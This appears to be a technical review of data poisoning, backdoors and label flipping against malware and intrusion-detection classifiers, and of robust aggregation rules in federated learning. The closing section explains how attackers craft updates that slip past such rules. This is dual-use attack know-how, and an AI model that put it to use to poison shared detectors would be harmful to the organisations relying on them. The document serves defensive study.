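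Later work showed that a backdoor can be hard to detect but fairly easy to remove. *PBP* repairs a trained neural network using a small set of clean files, without knowing the trigger or even whether there is one. It first trains a new network on the clean files while making its internal activity resemble that of the original. It flags the parts that change most during this training as likely to carry the backdoor. It then adds noise to the original network and retrains it, periodically reversing the training step for the flagged parts to remove the backdoor.

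Nguyen, Tran and colleagues tested the repair on both attacks. With 1 per cent of the training data poisoned, it cut the success rate of the one-family attack from 99.9 to 13.3 per cent and that of the explanation-guided attack from 98.8 to 15.4 per cent. At other poisoning rates, the one-family attack's success rate fell below 5 per cent, while the explanation-guided attack's never fell below 15 per cent. Some simpler retraining methods also removed the one-family backdoor when the attacker had poisoned at least 2 per cent of the data, but none worked against the explanation-guided attack. This fits the finding that the blended trigger fools even a clean network, so removing the backdoor would not stop it.

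The repair lowered accuracy on clean Windows files from 98.9 to 96.5 per cent, mainly because the classifier began to flag harmless files. Harmless files made up half the test set, so if they accounted for all the extra errors, about one in 20 harmless files would be newly flagged. On the Android data, further training recovered most of the lost accuracy at the lowest poisoning rate, 0.5 per cent, but less than half of it at the higher rates. Even the lowest rate was five times the rate Yang and colleagues used, so it is unclear how well the repair works against their original attack.

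Severi and colleagues had to assume that the attacker knew which features the classifier used, but in *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) the attacker needs only to submit files and see the scores. *RAMP* targets classifiers that read a program's raw bytes. The attacker first alters harmless programs so that the classifier is less able to recognise them as harmless, and then adds the trigger. When the classifier is next updated on these files, the trigger is the easiest clue to their benign label. The alteration raised the attack's success most when there were few poisoned files, and the defences tested gave limited protection. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines how the values chosen for a trigger affect both its success and the chance that a filter will find it, a trade-off also present in the 2020 work.

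### What happens in a federation

All the attacks and defences described so far assume central training, in which one company holds the files. Researchers studying federated malware detection have asked different questions. Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues (2021) used N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from nine household devices infected with two botnets, Mirai and BASHLITE, in *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices*. Their classifier therefore examined network traffic rather than files. Eight participants each held the data from one device, and the researchers used data from the ninth to test whether the model worked on a device it had not seen.

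Between one and three participants were hostile, and they either reversed all their labels or sent destructive updates, scaled up much as in model replacement. In one attack, a single hostile participant multiplied its update by −15. If the seven honest participants each send an update of 1, the average is (7 − 15)/8 = −1, so the model moves as far backwards as it should have moved forwards. Under plain averaging, one such participant made the detector give the same answer for every input.

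Taking the median of the participants' values for each model parameter helped against the destructive updates, but not reliably. When one participant reversed its labels, the median gave an average F1 score of 90 per cent over 45 runs, but the worst run scored zero. When three did so, the average score fell to about 14 per cent, lower than with plain averaging.

These attacks aimed to ruin the detector altogether. Rey and colleagues also combined the ten kinds of Mirai and BASHLITE attack into a single "attack" class, so their scores would not show whether the model had stopped detecting one of them.

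*FED-IIoT* (Taheri, Shojafar and colleagues, 2021) is closer to the file-based attacks, as it studies a federation that detects malicious Android apps on industrial devices. The attackers create poisoned data with generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks in which one learns to produce convincing fakes by trying to fool the other. The coordinator uses the same technique to look for anomalies among the contributions. The defence was about 8 per cent more accurate than existing methods on three datasets. However, Yang and colleagues' attack left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a classifier has a one-family backdoor.

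The results from central training should partly carry over to federated training. If participants send an update after every small training step, the weighted average of their updates equals a step on the pooled data, and poisoned files should have much the same effect as in central training. Without attackers, Rey and colleagues' federation came very close to central training when it worked this way. If participants train for longer between rounds, the match is less close. In a federation of ten equal members, the 0.1 per cent of poisoned files in Yang and colleagues' attack would be 1 per cent of one member's data if that member held them all.

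A hostile participant would also have more freedom than an outsider who submits files. It can mislabel its own data or alter its update directly, so the clean-label restriction no longer applies. The coordinator can't use the filters that Severi and colleagues tested, because it never sees the training files. It could still try to repair the finished model if it had enough clean files of its own.

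A federated classifier that misses a malware family may have been poisoned, or too few of its participants may have seen that family. Taiwo, Nişan and Athallah (2026), in *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity*, trained federated classifiers to recognise malware families from files converted into images. Accuracy and stability both fell as the participants' data became less alike, and accuracy was higher in rounds that included a wider mix of families.

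## How much harm does simple label flipping do?

Simple label flipping can do almost no harm, or it can make a shared detector miss a whole class of attack. Much of the difference comes from the share of training examples with wrong labels, which ranges from under 3 per cent to 40 per cent in the experiments described here.

In untargeted flipping, a hostile participant reverses the labels of randomly chosen examples. Most traffic is benign, so most of the reversed labels mark harmless flows as attacks, which encourages false alarms. In targeted flipping, the participant relabels one class as another, for instance a botnet's traffic as benign. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) that the attacker does not need to know the model's design, the training method or what data the others hold. It changes its own labels and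 runs the normal training software, which then produces a harmful update.

### How wrong labels move a model

Suppose a detector gives each flow a score $s$ and converts it into a probability $p$ that the flow is an attack. The label $y$ is 1 for an attack and 0 for benign traffic. With the usual training objective, cross-entropy loss $L$, the slope that training follows downhill is:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = p - y$$

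If the detector rates a botnet flow at $p = 0.9$, the correct label gives a slope of −0.1, so training raises the score slightly. The flipped label gives a slope of +0.9, which pushes the score down nine times as strongly, so one wrong label cancels nine correct ones at that score.

The pushes from correct and wrong labels even out as the model becomes less certain. If a fraction $f$ of the botnet's examples are mislabelled, they balance where $(1-f)(1-p) = fp$, which gives $p = 1 - f$. With a tenth of the labels wrong, the detector settles at 90 per cent and still raises the alarm. In this idealised case, its classification changes only when more than half the labels are wrong. Real federations can fail earlier, because flows differ from one another and because averaging separately trained models differs from training on pooled data.

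The harm from label flipping depends on the share of wrong labels within the class under attack. If only two of ten equal participants have seen a certain botnet, and a hostile one labels all its botnet traffic benign, roughly half of the federation's examples of that botnet are mislabeled, even though the other nine participants are honest. A rare attack family should therefore be much easier to hide than a common one.

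### Why published results differ so much

*Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel, 2025) is the most direct study of this question for intrusion detection. It found effects ranging from severe to highly mitigated, depending on the dataset's characteristics and the hyperparameters, which are the settings chosen before training. An earlier version, *Systematic Analysis of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel, 2024), found that targeted attacks in particular could do significant damage. A single figure for the harm of label flipping would therefore mean little without the dataset and hyperparameters used to produce it. Few studies have varied these systematically. Busnel and Lavaur cite only one other work that moves in this direction, *Parameterizing poisoning attacks in federated learning-based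 intrusion detection* (Merzouk, Cuppens and colleagues, 2023).

In experiments on images, the harm depends heavily on the amount of flipping. In *AntiFLipper*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier of small colour photographs across 20 participants, whose data differed moderately. The attackers swapped labels between fixed pairs of classes, and the coordinator used FedAvg with equal weights and no defence. The third column below is the product of the first two, and is approximate because the participants held different amounts of data.

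| Hostile participants | Labels each one flipped | Wrong labels overall | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | All | 10% | 74.3% |
| 40% | A quarter | 10% | 73.6% |
| 40% | Half | 20% | 71.9% |
| 30% | All | 30% | 61.0% |
| 40% | All | 40% | 44.2% |

A few attackers who flipped all their labels did about as much harm as many attackers who each flipped a few, and the harm was slight in both cases. The harm grew quickly beyond 20 per cent. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent when 40 per cent of participants flipped every label, and nearly all the errors were the label swaps the attackers had trained for.

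Tolpegin and colleagues measured how targeted flipping affects the class under attack. Their federation had 50 participants with similar data, and the hostile ones relabelled every dog as a cat. Recall for dogs, the share of dogs that the model classified correctly, fell by 8 percentage points when 10 per cent of participants were hostile, by 25 points at 20 per cent and by about 50 points at 30 per cent. At 40 per cent, recall fell to zero.

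The attack's effect depended little on how easily the clean model confused the two classes. That model had mistaken 200 dogs for cats but only 16 aeroplanes for birds, yet with 30 per cent of participants hostile, the two attacks reduced recall by almost the same amount. By analogy, flipped labels might hide an attack even if it does not resemble normal traffic. The dataset did matter, since with the same share of attackers, recall was 20 per cent for dogs and 58 per cent for coats in a set of clothing pictures.

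*Adapt-LFA*, a study of intrusion detection for connected devices, describes a more careful attack that uses the model's gradients (the slopes that training follows) to choose label flips that cause as many errors as possible. The attacker needs access to the model, which every participant in a federation has.

### Two experiments that found little harm

Nothing much happened to the shared detector in *BRFID*, even though one of its three participants flipped up to 60 per cent of its labels. The participants trained on CICIDS2017, a public collection of network traffic. The accuracy of the shared detector never fell by more than 0.02 percentage points, while the attacker's own model deteriorated badly:

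| Labels flipped by the attacker | Shared detector | Attacker's own model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The shared detector was a forest of decision trees. Each of the three participants trained 100 trees, and the coordinator combined all 300, which then voted on every flow. Even if all 100 of the attacker's trees voted wrongly, more than 50 of the 200 honest trees would also have to be wrong to form a majority. This hardly ever happens on traffic that honest trees classify almost perfectly.

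FedAvg averages the attacker's parameters into the one model that everybody uses, without a vote, so the protection in *BRFID* does not carry over to it. FedAvg would not necessarily have collapsed here, though. With equal shares of data, flipping 60 per cent of one participant's labels makes about 20 per cent of all labels wrong, and Rahman and colleagues' classifier lost only a few points at that level. *BRFID* expects measurable damage under FedAvg but leaves the test to future work, and its results come from a single run.

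About a fifth of CICIDS2017 is attack traffic, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score around 80 per cent on a test set with the same mix. The attacker's model, at 84.33 per cent, was hardly better. Yet even that score is surprisingly high if the attacker really flipped 60 per cent of its labels at random, because a model trained on mostly wrong labels should be wrong more often than right. The paper does not explain this.

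Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues, in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, also found that label flipping had little effect, this time under FedAvg. One of the ten participants was hostile and flipped between 1 and 25 per cent of its labels. The researchers say the attack failed because the coordinator could easily detect it. Dilution is a simpler explanation, because FedAvg cannot detect attacks and, if the participants held equal amounts of data, at most 2.5 per cent of the federation's labels were wrong.

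Their attack success rate adds little to plain accuracy. They calculated it by reversing every label in the test set and counting how often the model's predictions matched the reversed labels. Because the detector has only two classes, benign and malicious, this is its ordinary error rate, which doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in one kind of attack.

Nowroozi and colleagues had more success with feature poisoning, in which the attacker alters the values in the data. They used a random forest to find the features that most influence a classifier, then changed those. The attack succeeded while overall accuracy stayed high. Random flipping, tested at one low level, was less effective than these carefully chosen changes. This result does not show how feature poisoning would compare with targeted flipping, or with flipping by several participants at once.

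### What overall accuracy can hide

Benchmark traffic is often easy to classify. *BRFID*'s detector got only one flow in 2,500 wrong before the attack, and the paper cites earlier work showing that benchmarks tend to be cleaner and more stable than the networks where detectors are deployed. A modest number of wrong labels may have little effect on such easy data, so these results probably understate the risk to detectors facing messier traffic. Heavy flipping can still do serious harm on easy data, as the collapse on handwritten digits showed.

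High scores create a separate problem when one attack class is rare. Suppose a test set holds 100,000 flows, of which 80,000 are benign and 20,000 belong to nine attack families. One family, a botnet, accounts for 200 flows, and the other eight are equal in size. The clean detector catches every botnet flow and misses five flows from each of the other families, or 40 in total. After targeted flipping, the detector labels all 200 botnet flows benign and otherwise behaves as before.

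| Measure | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overall accuracy | 99.96% | 99.76% |
| Macro-F1 with two classes, benign and attack | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Macro-F1 with ten classes | 0.999 | 0.899 |
| Recall for the botnet | 100% | 0% |

Accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, which an operator could easily mistake for normal variation between training runs. Macro-F1 drops noticeably only if the evaluation treats the botnet as its own class instead of grouping all attacks together. Even then, an operator would have to check the scores for individual classes to learn which one the model no longer detects.

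Tolpegin and colleagues' experiment had a milder form of the same problem. When the model stopped recognising dogs altogether, its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3 to 74.4 per cent. Dogs made up a tenth of the test images, so missing all of them could lower accuracy by at most ten points. In network data, one family may account for a fraction of a per cent of the flows, so the limit is far lower.

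*BRFID* gave its participants different mixtures of attacks, sending 60 per cent of each type to one participant and sharing out the rest. The hostile participant therefore held most of the examples of some types, and its flipped labels were most likely to make the model miss those types. The paper gives no results for individual types, so the model may have missed more of these attacks even though its overall accuracy stayed stable.

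### Timing and recovery

The effect of label flipping, like that of an early backdoor, can fade if the attacker stops soon enough. Tolpegin and colleagues found that a model could still become accurate after poisoning in the early rounds, and that attackers did the most damage when they took part often and late in training. Recovery depends on honest participants with correctly labelled examples of the class, so an intrusion detector will probably recover more slowly if few of them have seen the type of attack that was mislabelled.

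### Finding participants who flip labels

Label flipping can be detectable because the shared model's predictions will differ from a participant's wrong labels. Rahman and colleagues built their defence, *AntiFLipper*, on this mismatch. Each participant tests the current model on its own data and reports, for every class, how many examples it holds and how many the model got right. The coordinator pools the reports to estimate the model's accuracy on each class, then calculates what accuracy each participant should have reported, given its mix of classes.

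Suppose the model is right 90 per cent of the time on one class and 50 per cent on another. A participant with a fifth of its data in the first class and the rest in the second should report an accuracy of about 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58 per cent. A report of 57 per cent would not be suspicious, even if the average across the federation were 75. A participant with equal amounts of each class should report 70 per cent, so a report of 30 would be suspicious.

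With very uneven data and no attackers, the coordinator excluded an average of 18.3 of the 20 honest participants when it judged them on raw accuracy, but none when it corrected for class mix. With moderately uneven data and 40 per cent of participants flipping every label, *AntiFLipper* excluded every attacker and no honest participant, and accuracy rose from 44.2 to 72.0 per cent. It also excluded every attacker when they flipped only some labels, but accuracy was slightly lower than with no defence because the attackers' correctly labelled data was lost too.

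An attacker can lie by testing the model on its original labels and reporting those results. *AntiFLipper* therefore also compares the direction of each participant's final-layer update with the others'. The comparison caught all the lying attackers when the data were moderately uneven. With very uneven data, it found one attacker in 24, and the model was no more accurate than with undefended FedAvg. This agrees with Lavaur and colleagues' conclusion that label flipping is hard to counter when participants' data differ, as they usually do between organisations.

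Rahman and colleagues tested only on images. A security federation would also have to accept that the reports reveal how many examples of each class a member holds, and so which attacks that member has seen.

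## How do robust aggregation rules work, and what do they guarantee?

A robust aggregation rule is a formula for combining participants' updates that a few extreme updates cannot control. A coordinator that uses one instead of a weighted average can limit the harm a hostile participant does without identifying that participant.

In a model with one parameter and five equally weighted participants, four honest participants send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.075, and an attacker sends −20. The average of all five is (4.3 − 20)/5 = −3.14, so the model moves about three times as far as it should, in the wrong direction. If the attacker sends −200, the average is −39.14. Each further unit the attacker subtracts lowers the average by another fifth of a unit, without limit.

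### Rules that treat each number separately

For each number in the model, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle one of the participants' values:

$$[F]_j = \operatorname{median}(u_{1,j},\, u_{2,j},\, \dots,\, u_{n,j})$$

Here $u_{i,j}$ is the change that participant $i$ proposes to number $j$, and $n$ is the number of participants. The example's values in order are −20, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, so the median is 1.0. Replacing −20 with −200 doesn't change the median, because only the order matters. The drawback is that the median uses just one or two values for each number and ignores how large the others are.

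The trimmed mean uses more of them. It drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values and averages the rest:

$$[F]_j = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{i \in M_j} u_{i,j}$$

where $M_j$ is the set of participants whose values remain. With $f = 1$, it drops −20 and 1.3, and the other three average 1.0. In a federation of 20 with $f = 2$, it would average 16 values where the median would use two. However, the coordinator has to choose $f$ in advance. If two participants had sent −20 alongside honest values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, cutting one value from each end would leave one −20 in place and give −6.03.

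With four participants and $f = 1$, the two rules are identical, since both average the middle two values. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) gives this as the reason they performed almost identically in its experiments. Both take little compute, as the coordinator only has to sort $n$ values for each number.

### Rules that compare whole updates

The geometric median treats each update as a point in space and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all of them:

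$$F = \arg\min_{z} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert u_i - z \rVert$$

The ordinary average minimises the total *squared* distance to the updates, which gives a distant update a very strong pull. The geometric median uses plain distances, so every update pulls equally hard however far away it is. When each update is a single number, the geometric median is the same as the ordinary median, so the example again gives 1.0. When updates contain more numbers, there is no direct formula, and the coordinator approximates the answer in repeated steps.

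Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum in 2017, naming it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine empire. Krum chooses one participant's update and discards the rest. It gives each update a score, the sum of the squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, and takes the update with the lowest:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ is the set of those neighbours. With five participants and one assumed attacker, each update has two neighbours. The value 1.0 scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Both 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.05, 1.3 scores 0.13 and −20 scores about 878, so Krum returns 1.0.

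Counting only near neighbours is essential. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two attackers can defeat a rule that chooses the value with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose one attacker sends −100 alongside the four honest values, which pulls the average far away from them. The other then sends −19.14, which is the average of all six values. The average has the smallest possible total of squared distances, so the rule would choose −19.14.

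Krum compares every pair of updates, which takes 45 comparisons for ten companies but about 12.5 million for 5,000 devices. Each comparison covers every number in the model. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), a paper on sharing threat intelligence, identifies this as an obstacle to scaling and describes the median and trimmed mean as more efficient.

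Multi-Krum wastes less of the participants' work by averaging the $m$ updates with the lowest scores:

$$F = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in S_m} u_i$$

where $S_m$ is the set of those updates. A common choice is $m = n - f$, which here keeps the four honest updates and gives 1.075, exactly the honest average. If the coordinator assumes too few attackers, a hostile update may be among those it averages.

### Rules that limit size

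Norm clipping shortens any update longer than a limit $\tau$ and then takes the average. The coordinator may also add random noise:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}$$

With a limit of 1.5 and no noise, −20 becomes −1.5 and the result is 0.56. The model moves in the right direction, but only about half as far as it should. No participant can add more than $\tau/n$ to the average in one round, which weakens model replacement, though an attacker can repeat the attack in every round. The coordinator measures each update separately, so the rule takes very little computation. If the limit is too low, it also shortens useful honest updates.

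Noise is meant to drown out small, deliberate changes such as a backdoor, but it can also drown out ordinary learning. On a standard set of small photographs, Lian and colleagues used a noise level of 0.001, although in a trial run it had lowered accuracy on clean images by 19.9 percentage points for one network and 35.9 for another. Such a low noise level can lower accuracy so much because the coordinator adds noise to every number in the model, every round. In a model with ten million numbers, a noise level of 0.001 adds a random update of length 3.2 each round.

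Centered clipping measures each update from a reference point $v$, often the previous round's result, and limits its distance from there:

$$v_{k+1} = v_k + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - v_k)\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i - v_k \rVert}\right)$$

Starting from 1.0 with a radius of 0.5, clipping shrinks the attacker's pull from −21 to −0.5. The first step gives 0.96, and further steps settle at 0.95. The result stays slightly low because the attacker's clipped update still pulls it down at every step. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that this bias grows with the share of attackers and with the differences between honest updates, and that it builds up over rounds. Their alternative ignores any update outside the radius, which gives 1.075 in the example. It needs a sensible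 starting point, because from zero a fixed radius of 0.5 would exclude all five updates and the model would never move. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using a wider radius when the current point is further from the honest average.

| Rule | Result | What the coordinator must choose |
|---|---:|---|
| Average of the honest four | 1.075 | – |
| Average of all five | −3.14 | Nothing |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | Nothing |
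| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | Number of values to cut |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | Nothing, apart from when to stop |
| Krum | 1.0 | Assumed number of attackers |
| Multi-Krum, keeping four | 1.075 | Assumed number of attackers, updates to keep |
| Norm clipping at 1.5 | 0.56 | Limit |
| Centered clipping, radius 0.5 | 0.95 | Radius, starting point |

All of these rules work on one round at a time. *PoCQ* (2026) points out that robust aggregation keeps no record of how participants have behaved and does not exclude anyone from the federation.

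### When updates have thousands of numbers

The rules agree less in a real model. Suppose three honest participants send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), perhaps because each has seen a different attack. The average and the geometric median are both (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model learns nothing from them. Krum returns one of the three updates and discards the other two.

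Distance-based rules have a different problem. They can miss a large change to one number among many small differences. If two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of a million numbers, the distance between them is 10. An update that differs by the same amounts, plus 5 in a single number, is only 11.2 away. Bulyan addresses this by choosing candidates with Krum and then trimming the extreme values for each number, but it needs a larger federation, with at least $4f + 3$ participants.

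### Why no rule can tolerate half

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of hostile updates that can make it fail. It is effectively zero for a plain average, because one hostile update is enough in a federation of any size. Wang and colleagues list it as one-half for the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and centered clipping.

No aggregation rule that looks only at the updates can limit the error once half the participants are malicious. For example, two of four participants might send 1.0 and the other two −20. The right answer is 1.0 if the first pair is honest and −20 if the second pair is. The coordinator receives the same four numbers either way, so any rule must return the same answer, which will be wrong by at least 10.5 in one of the two cases. The attackers can make the error as large as they like by sending values further from the honest ones. *Byzantine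 Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) states the requirement for any robust rule as $n > 2f$, where $n$ is the number of participants and $f$ the number that are malicious. The limit does not apply to a coordinator that can also use a root dataset, a small clean dataset of its own.

Some rules need a larger honest majority. Krum's original guarantee requires at least $2f + 3$ participants, which means five to tolerate one attacker and seven to tolerate two. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) lowered the requirement to $n > 2f$ by counting one more neighbour in each score. In the running example, this change makes Krum return 1.1 instead of 1.0.

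Weighting participants by the size of their data, as FedAvg does, can lower the number of attackers a robust rule tolerates. A weighted median breaks down when attackers hold half the data, and a single participant may hold that much. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, demonstrated the problem on a federation of six dermatology centres, one of which held 53.4 per cent of the images. Under the weighted median, that centre's update became the shared model even when every centre was honest. Participants also report their own data sizes, so a hostile one could claim to hold more than half.

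### What the guarantees promise

The usual guarantee is that the result will be close to the honest average. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, expressed it like this:

$$\lVert F(u_1,\dots,u_n) - \bar{u}_H \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert u_i - \bar{u}_H \rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the set of honest participants and $\bar{u}_H$ is the average of their updates. The squared error can be at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. In the running example, the variance is 0.0219 and the median differs from the honest average by 0.075, so its squared error is 0.0056, about a quarter of the variance.

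A rule has to meet this limit for every possible set of updates, so $\kappa$ describes the worst case. $\kappa$ cannot be lower than $f/(n-2f)$. For one attacker among five, this minimum is one-third, which corresponds to an error of about 0.085 with the example's variance. The next table uses the formulas of Wang and colleagues and of Bareilles and colleagues to give upper limits on $\kappa$ for a federation of ten, so smaller values are better.

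| Rule | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest value possible for any rule | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 2.7 | 7.9 |
| Centered clipping | 1.0 | 4.0 | 14.4 |
| Multi-Krum, $m = n - f$ | 2.6 | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 5.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Krum | 6.6 | 7.8 | 10.2 |

The trimmed mean has the best guarantee against one or two attackers, and Multi-Krum's is about as good against three. This ranking is provisional because a rule may be better than anyone has yet proved. For example, Krum's true value with one attacker in ten is between 0.8 and 6.6. Bareilles and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after the rule appeared. However, the 2022 paper had already proved a related property for its altered version of the rule.

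Allouah and colleagues improved the weaker rules by having the coordinator, before applying them, replace each update with the average of its $n - f$ nearest updates, including the update itself. In the example, all four honest values become 1.075 and the attacker's becomes −4.25, so the median exactly equals the honest average.

Closeness in each round leads to a guarantee about training as a whole. For a rule with coefficient $\kappa$, Allouah and colleagues proved that after $T$ rounds:

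$$\lVert \nabla L_H(\hat{\theta}) \rVert^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,\bigl(L_H(\theta_0) - L^*\bigr)}{T}$$

The left side measures how steep the honest participants' average error, $L_H$, is at the final model $\hat{\theta}$. A value of zero would mean that small changes to the model could bring no immediate gain. On the right, $G$ limits how much the honest participants' slopes may differ, $L$ limits how sharply the slopes can change, and $L_H(\theta_0) - L^*$ is the gap between the starting error and the lowest possible one. More rounds shrink the last term but not $4\kappa G^2$, the error that comes from differences among honest participants. With a trimmed mean and two attackers among ten participants, $4\kappa G^2$ is more than ten times $G^2$, so the guarantee is weak if honest participants differ much.

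The theorem also assumes that each participant calculates one gradient per round from all its data. Participants in most federated detectors train for several passes before reporting, so it does not strictly apply to those detectors.

Blanchard and colleagues' original guarantee for Krum has a similar limit. It applies only while the honest updates' typical deviation from the true slope stays below a certain fraction of the slope's length, about 24 per cent with one attacker among five participants and 17 per cent with two among ten. The slope flattens as training nears its end, so the condition eventually fails and attackers can bias which update Krum chooses. Krum is therefore guaranteed only to bring the model into a fairly flat region. Participants can make that region smaller by calculating each update from more examples.

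### Why a robust model can still have a backdoor

None of these guarantees covers how the model handles a particular input. Suppose the attacker in the running example sends 0.95 instead of −20. Krum now gives 0.95 the lowest score, because it lies between 0.9 and 1.0, and returns it. The result is close to the honest average, as guaranteed, but the attacker alone has determined the new model. This is harmless when the model is a single number, but an update with a million numbers can be close to the others overall and still train the model to ignore one botnet.

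Even a perfect aggregation rule would return only the average of the honest updates, which may be poisoned, as it was in the attack on DÏoT.

### Two assumptions

All the guarantees depend on honest updates being reasonably similar. Blanchard and colleagues assumed that they were independent draws from the same distribution, as if every participant saw the same mixture of traffic. When honest updates are spread out, a rule can choose a value within their range and still move the model in the wrong direction. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with honest values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and hostile values of −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, while the honest average is +0.1. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, still describes robust aggregation as fragile when honest updates differ widely.

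Robust aggregation rules also assume a limit on the number of attackers, which a Sybil attack can exceed. Krum and the trimmed mean need the coordinator to estimate that limit. An estimate that is too low lets malicious updates through, while one that is too high discards honest updates.

*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) emphasises that the limit has to hold in every round. If 20 of 100 participants are hostile and the coordinator draws ten at random each round, at least half of those drawn will be hostile in about one round in 40. Such a round does not always ruin the model, since the outcome also depends on what the attackers send, but a long training run will include several.

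### A comparison in small federations

Malkani compared plain averaging with seven robust rules on medical data that was already divided between real institutions. The federations had four hospitals predicting heart disease, six regions predicting breast cancer survival and six centres classifying skin lesions. Each institution and each pair of institutions took a turn as the attacker. The attacks included label flipping, reversed updates and random noise. The study comprised 54,214 training runs, and another 30,130 planned configurations were impossible because the federation was too small for the rule. With four hospitals, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan could not tolerate even one attacker.

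When a large hospital turns hostile, the federation is attacked and also loses that hospital's honest data. To separate the two effects, Malkani compared the attacked model with a matching model trained without the hospital. The table shows the results for the two larger federations when every participant had equal weight. Scores are out of 100, and the damage columns show how much the attack changed the score when the largest participant was hostile, beyond the effect of losing its data.

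| Rule | Breast cancer, no attack | Breast cancer, damage | Skin lesions, no attack | Skin lesions, damage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain average | 82.0 | −18.8 | 49.6 | −8.5 |
| Median | 79.2 | −3.6 | 44.3 | −3.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.5 | −4.7 | 46.5 | −2.3 |
| Geometric median | 79.7 | −6.9 | 44.2 | −3.3 |
| Krum | 69.0 | −0.8 | 23.2 | +5.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 81.2 | −5.2 | 48.0 | +2.0 |
| Centered clipping | 81.9 | −8.7 | 49.4 | −2.9 |

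Every robust rule greatly reduced the damage. But with no attacker present, Krum scored 13 points below plain averaging on breast cancer and 26 points below on skin lesions, a loss few operators would accept. Multi-Krum scored higher on skin lesions with the attack than without it, because it rejected the hostile centre and included an honest one that it normally left out.

Malkani recommends centered clipping without weights as the best overall compromise, since it barely reduced performance when all participants were honest. The breast cancer results make that less clear, because attacks there did more than twice as much damage under centered clipping as under the median. An operator who thinks an attack unlikely might still prefer centered clipping. Operators of intrusion detectors should expect attacks, so they have reason to choose the median or the trimmed mean and accept a larger loss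 of performance when everyone is honest.

In the heart disease federation, unweighted robust rules helped little. Their final accuracy, averaged over all attackers and attacks, was between 64.1 and 65.0 per cent, compared with 64.3 for plain averaging. One attack that stayed within the normal spread of honest updates lowered accuracy at the worst-served hospital by 9.5 points under the median, but by almost nothing under plain averaging.

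When a large participant turned hostile in the heart disease and skin lesion federations, most of the damage under the unweighted robust rules came from the loss of its data. In the breast cancer federation, the attack itself usually did more harm than the missing data. With the unweighted median, the skin lesion model fell by 11.3 points when the largest centre attacked, but it would have fallen by 7.5 points if the centre had simply left. The attack itself therefore accounted for 3.8 points, and adding weights to the median raised that to 25.1. The weighted trimmed mean kept it to 3.0 points because it cut the extremes by number of participants and applied the weights only to what was left.

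Malkani tested mostly simple models with few parameters, and measured overall performance but not resistance to backdoors. The results are therefore more useful for choosing a rule for a federation of four or six members than for predicting how well that rule would protect a large neural network from a backdoor.

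## How do attackers defeat robust aggregation?

Attackers defeat robust aggregation by sending updates that look ordinary. A rule that rejects outliers must still accept the normal spread of honest updates, and attackers can do harm within that spread. In the one-parameter example, where the honest participants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, an attacker does at least as well by sending 0.89, just below the lowest honest value, as by sending −20. The median and trimmed mean are 1.0 in both cases, but with 0.89 Krum's result falls from 1.0 to 0.9 and Multi-Krum's from 1.075 to 0.97.

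These shifts are small, but an attacker can make them in many parameters at once. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest updates vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each. Two honest updates are then typically 14.1 apart. If an attacker starts from the honest average and moves every parameter by half a standard deviation, its update is only 11.2 from each honest one, so a distance-based rule will rank it above all of them. Honest deviations are random and largely cancel out, whereas the attacker chooses the direction of every shift.

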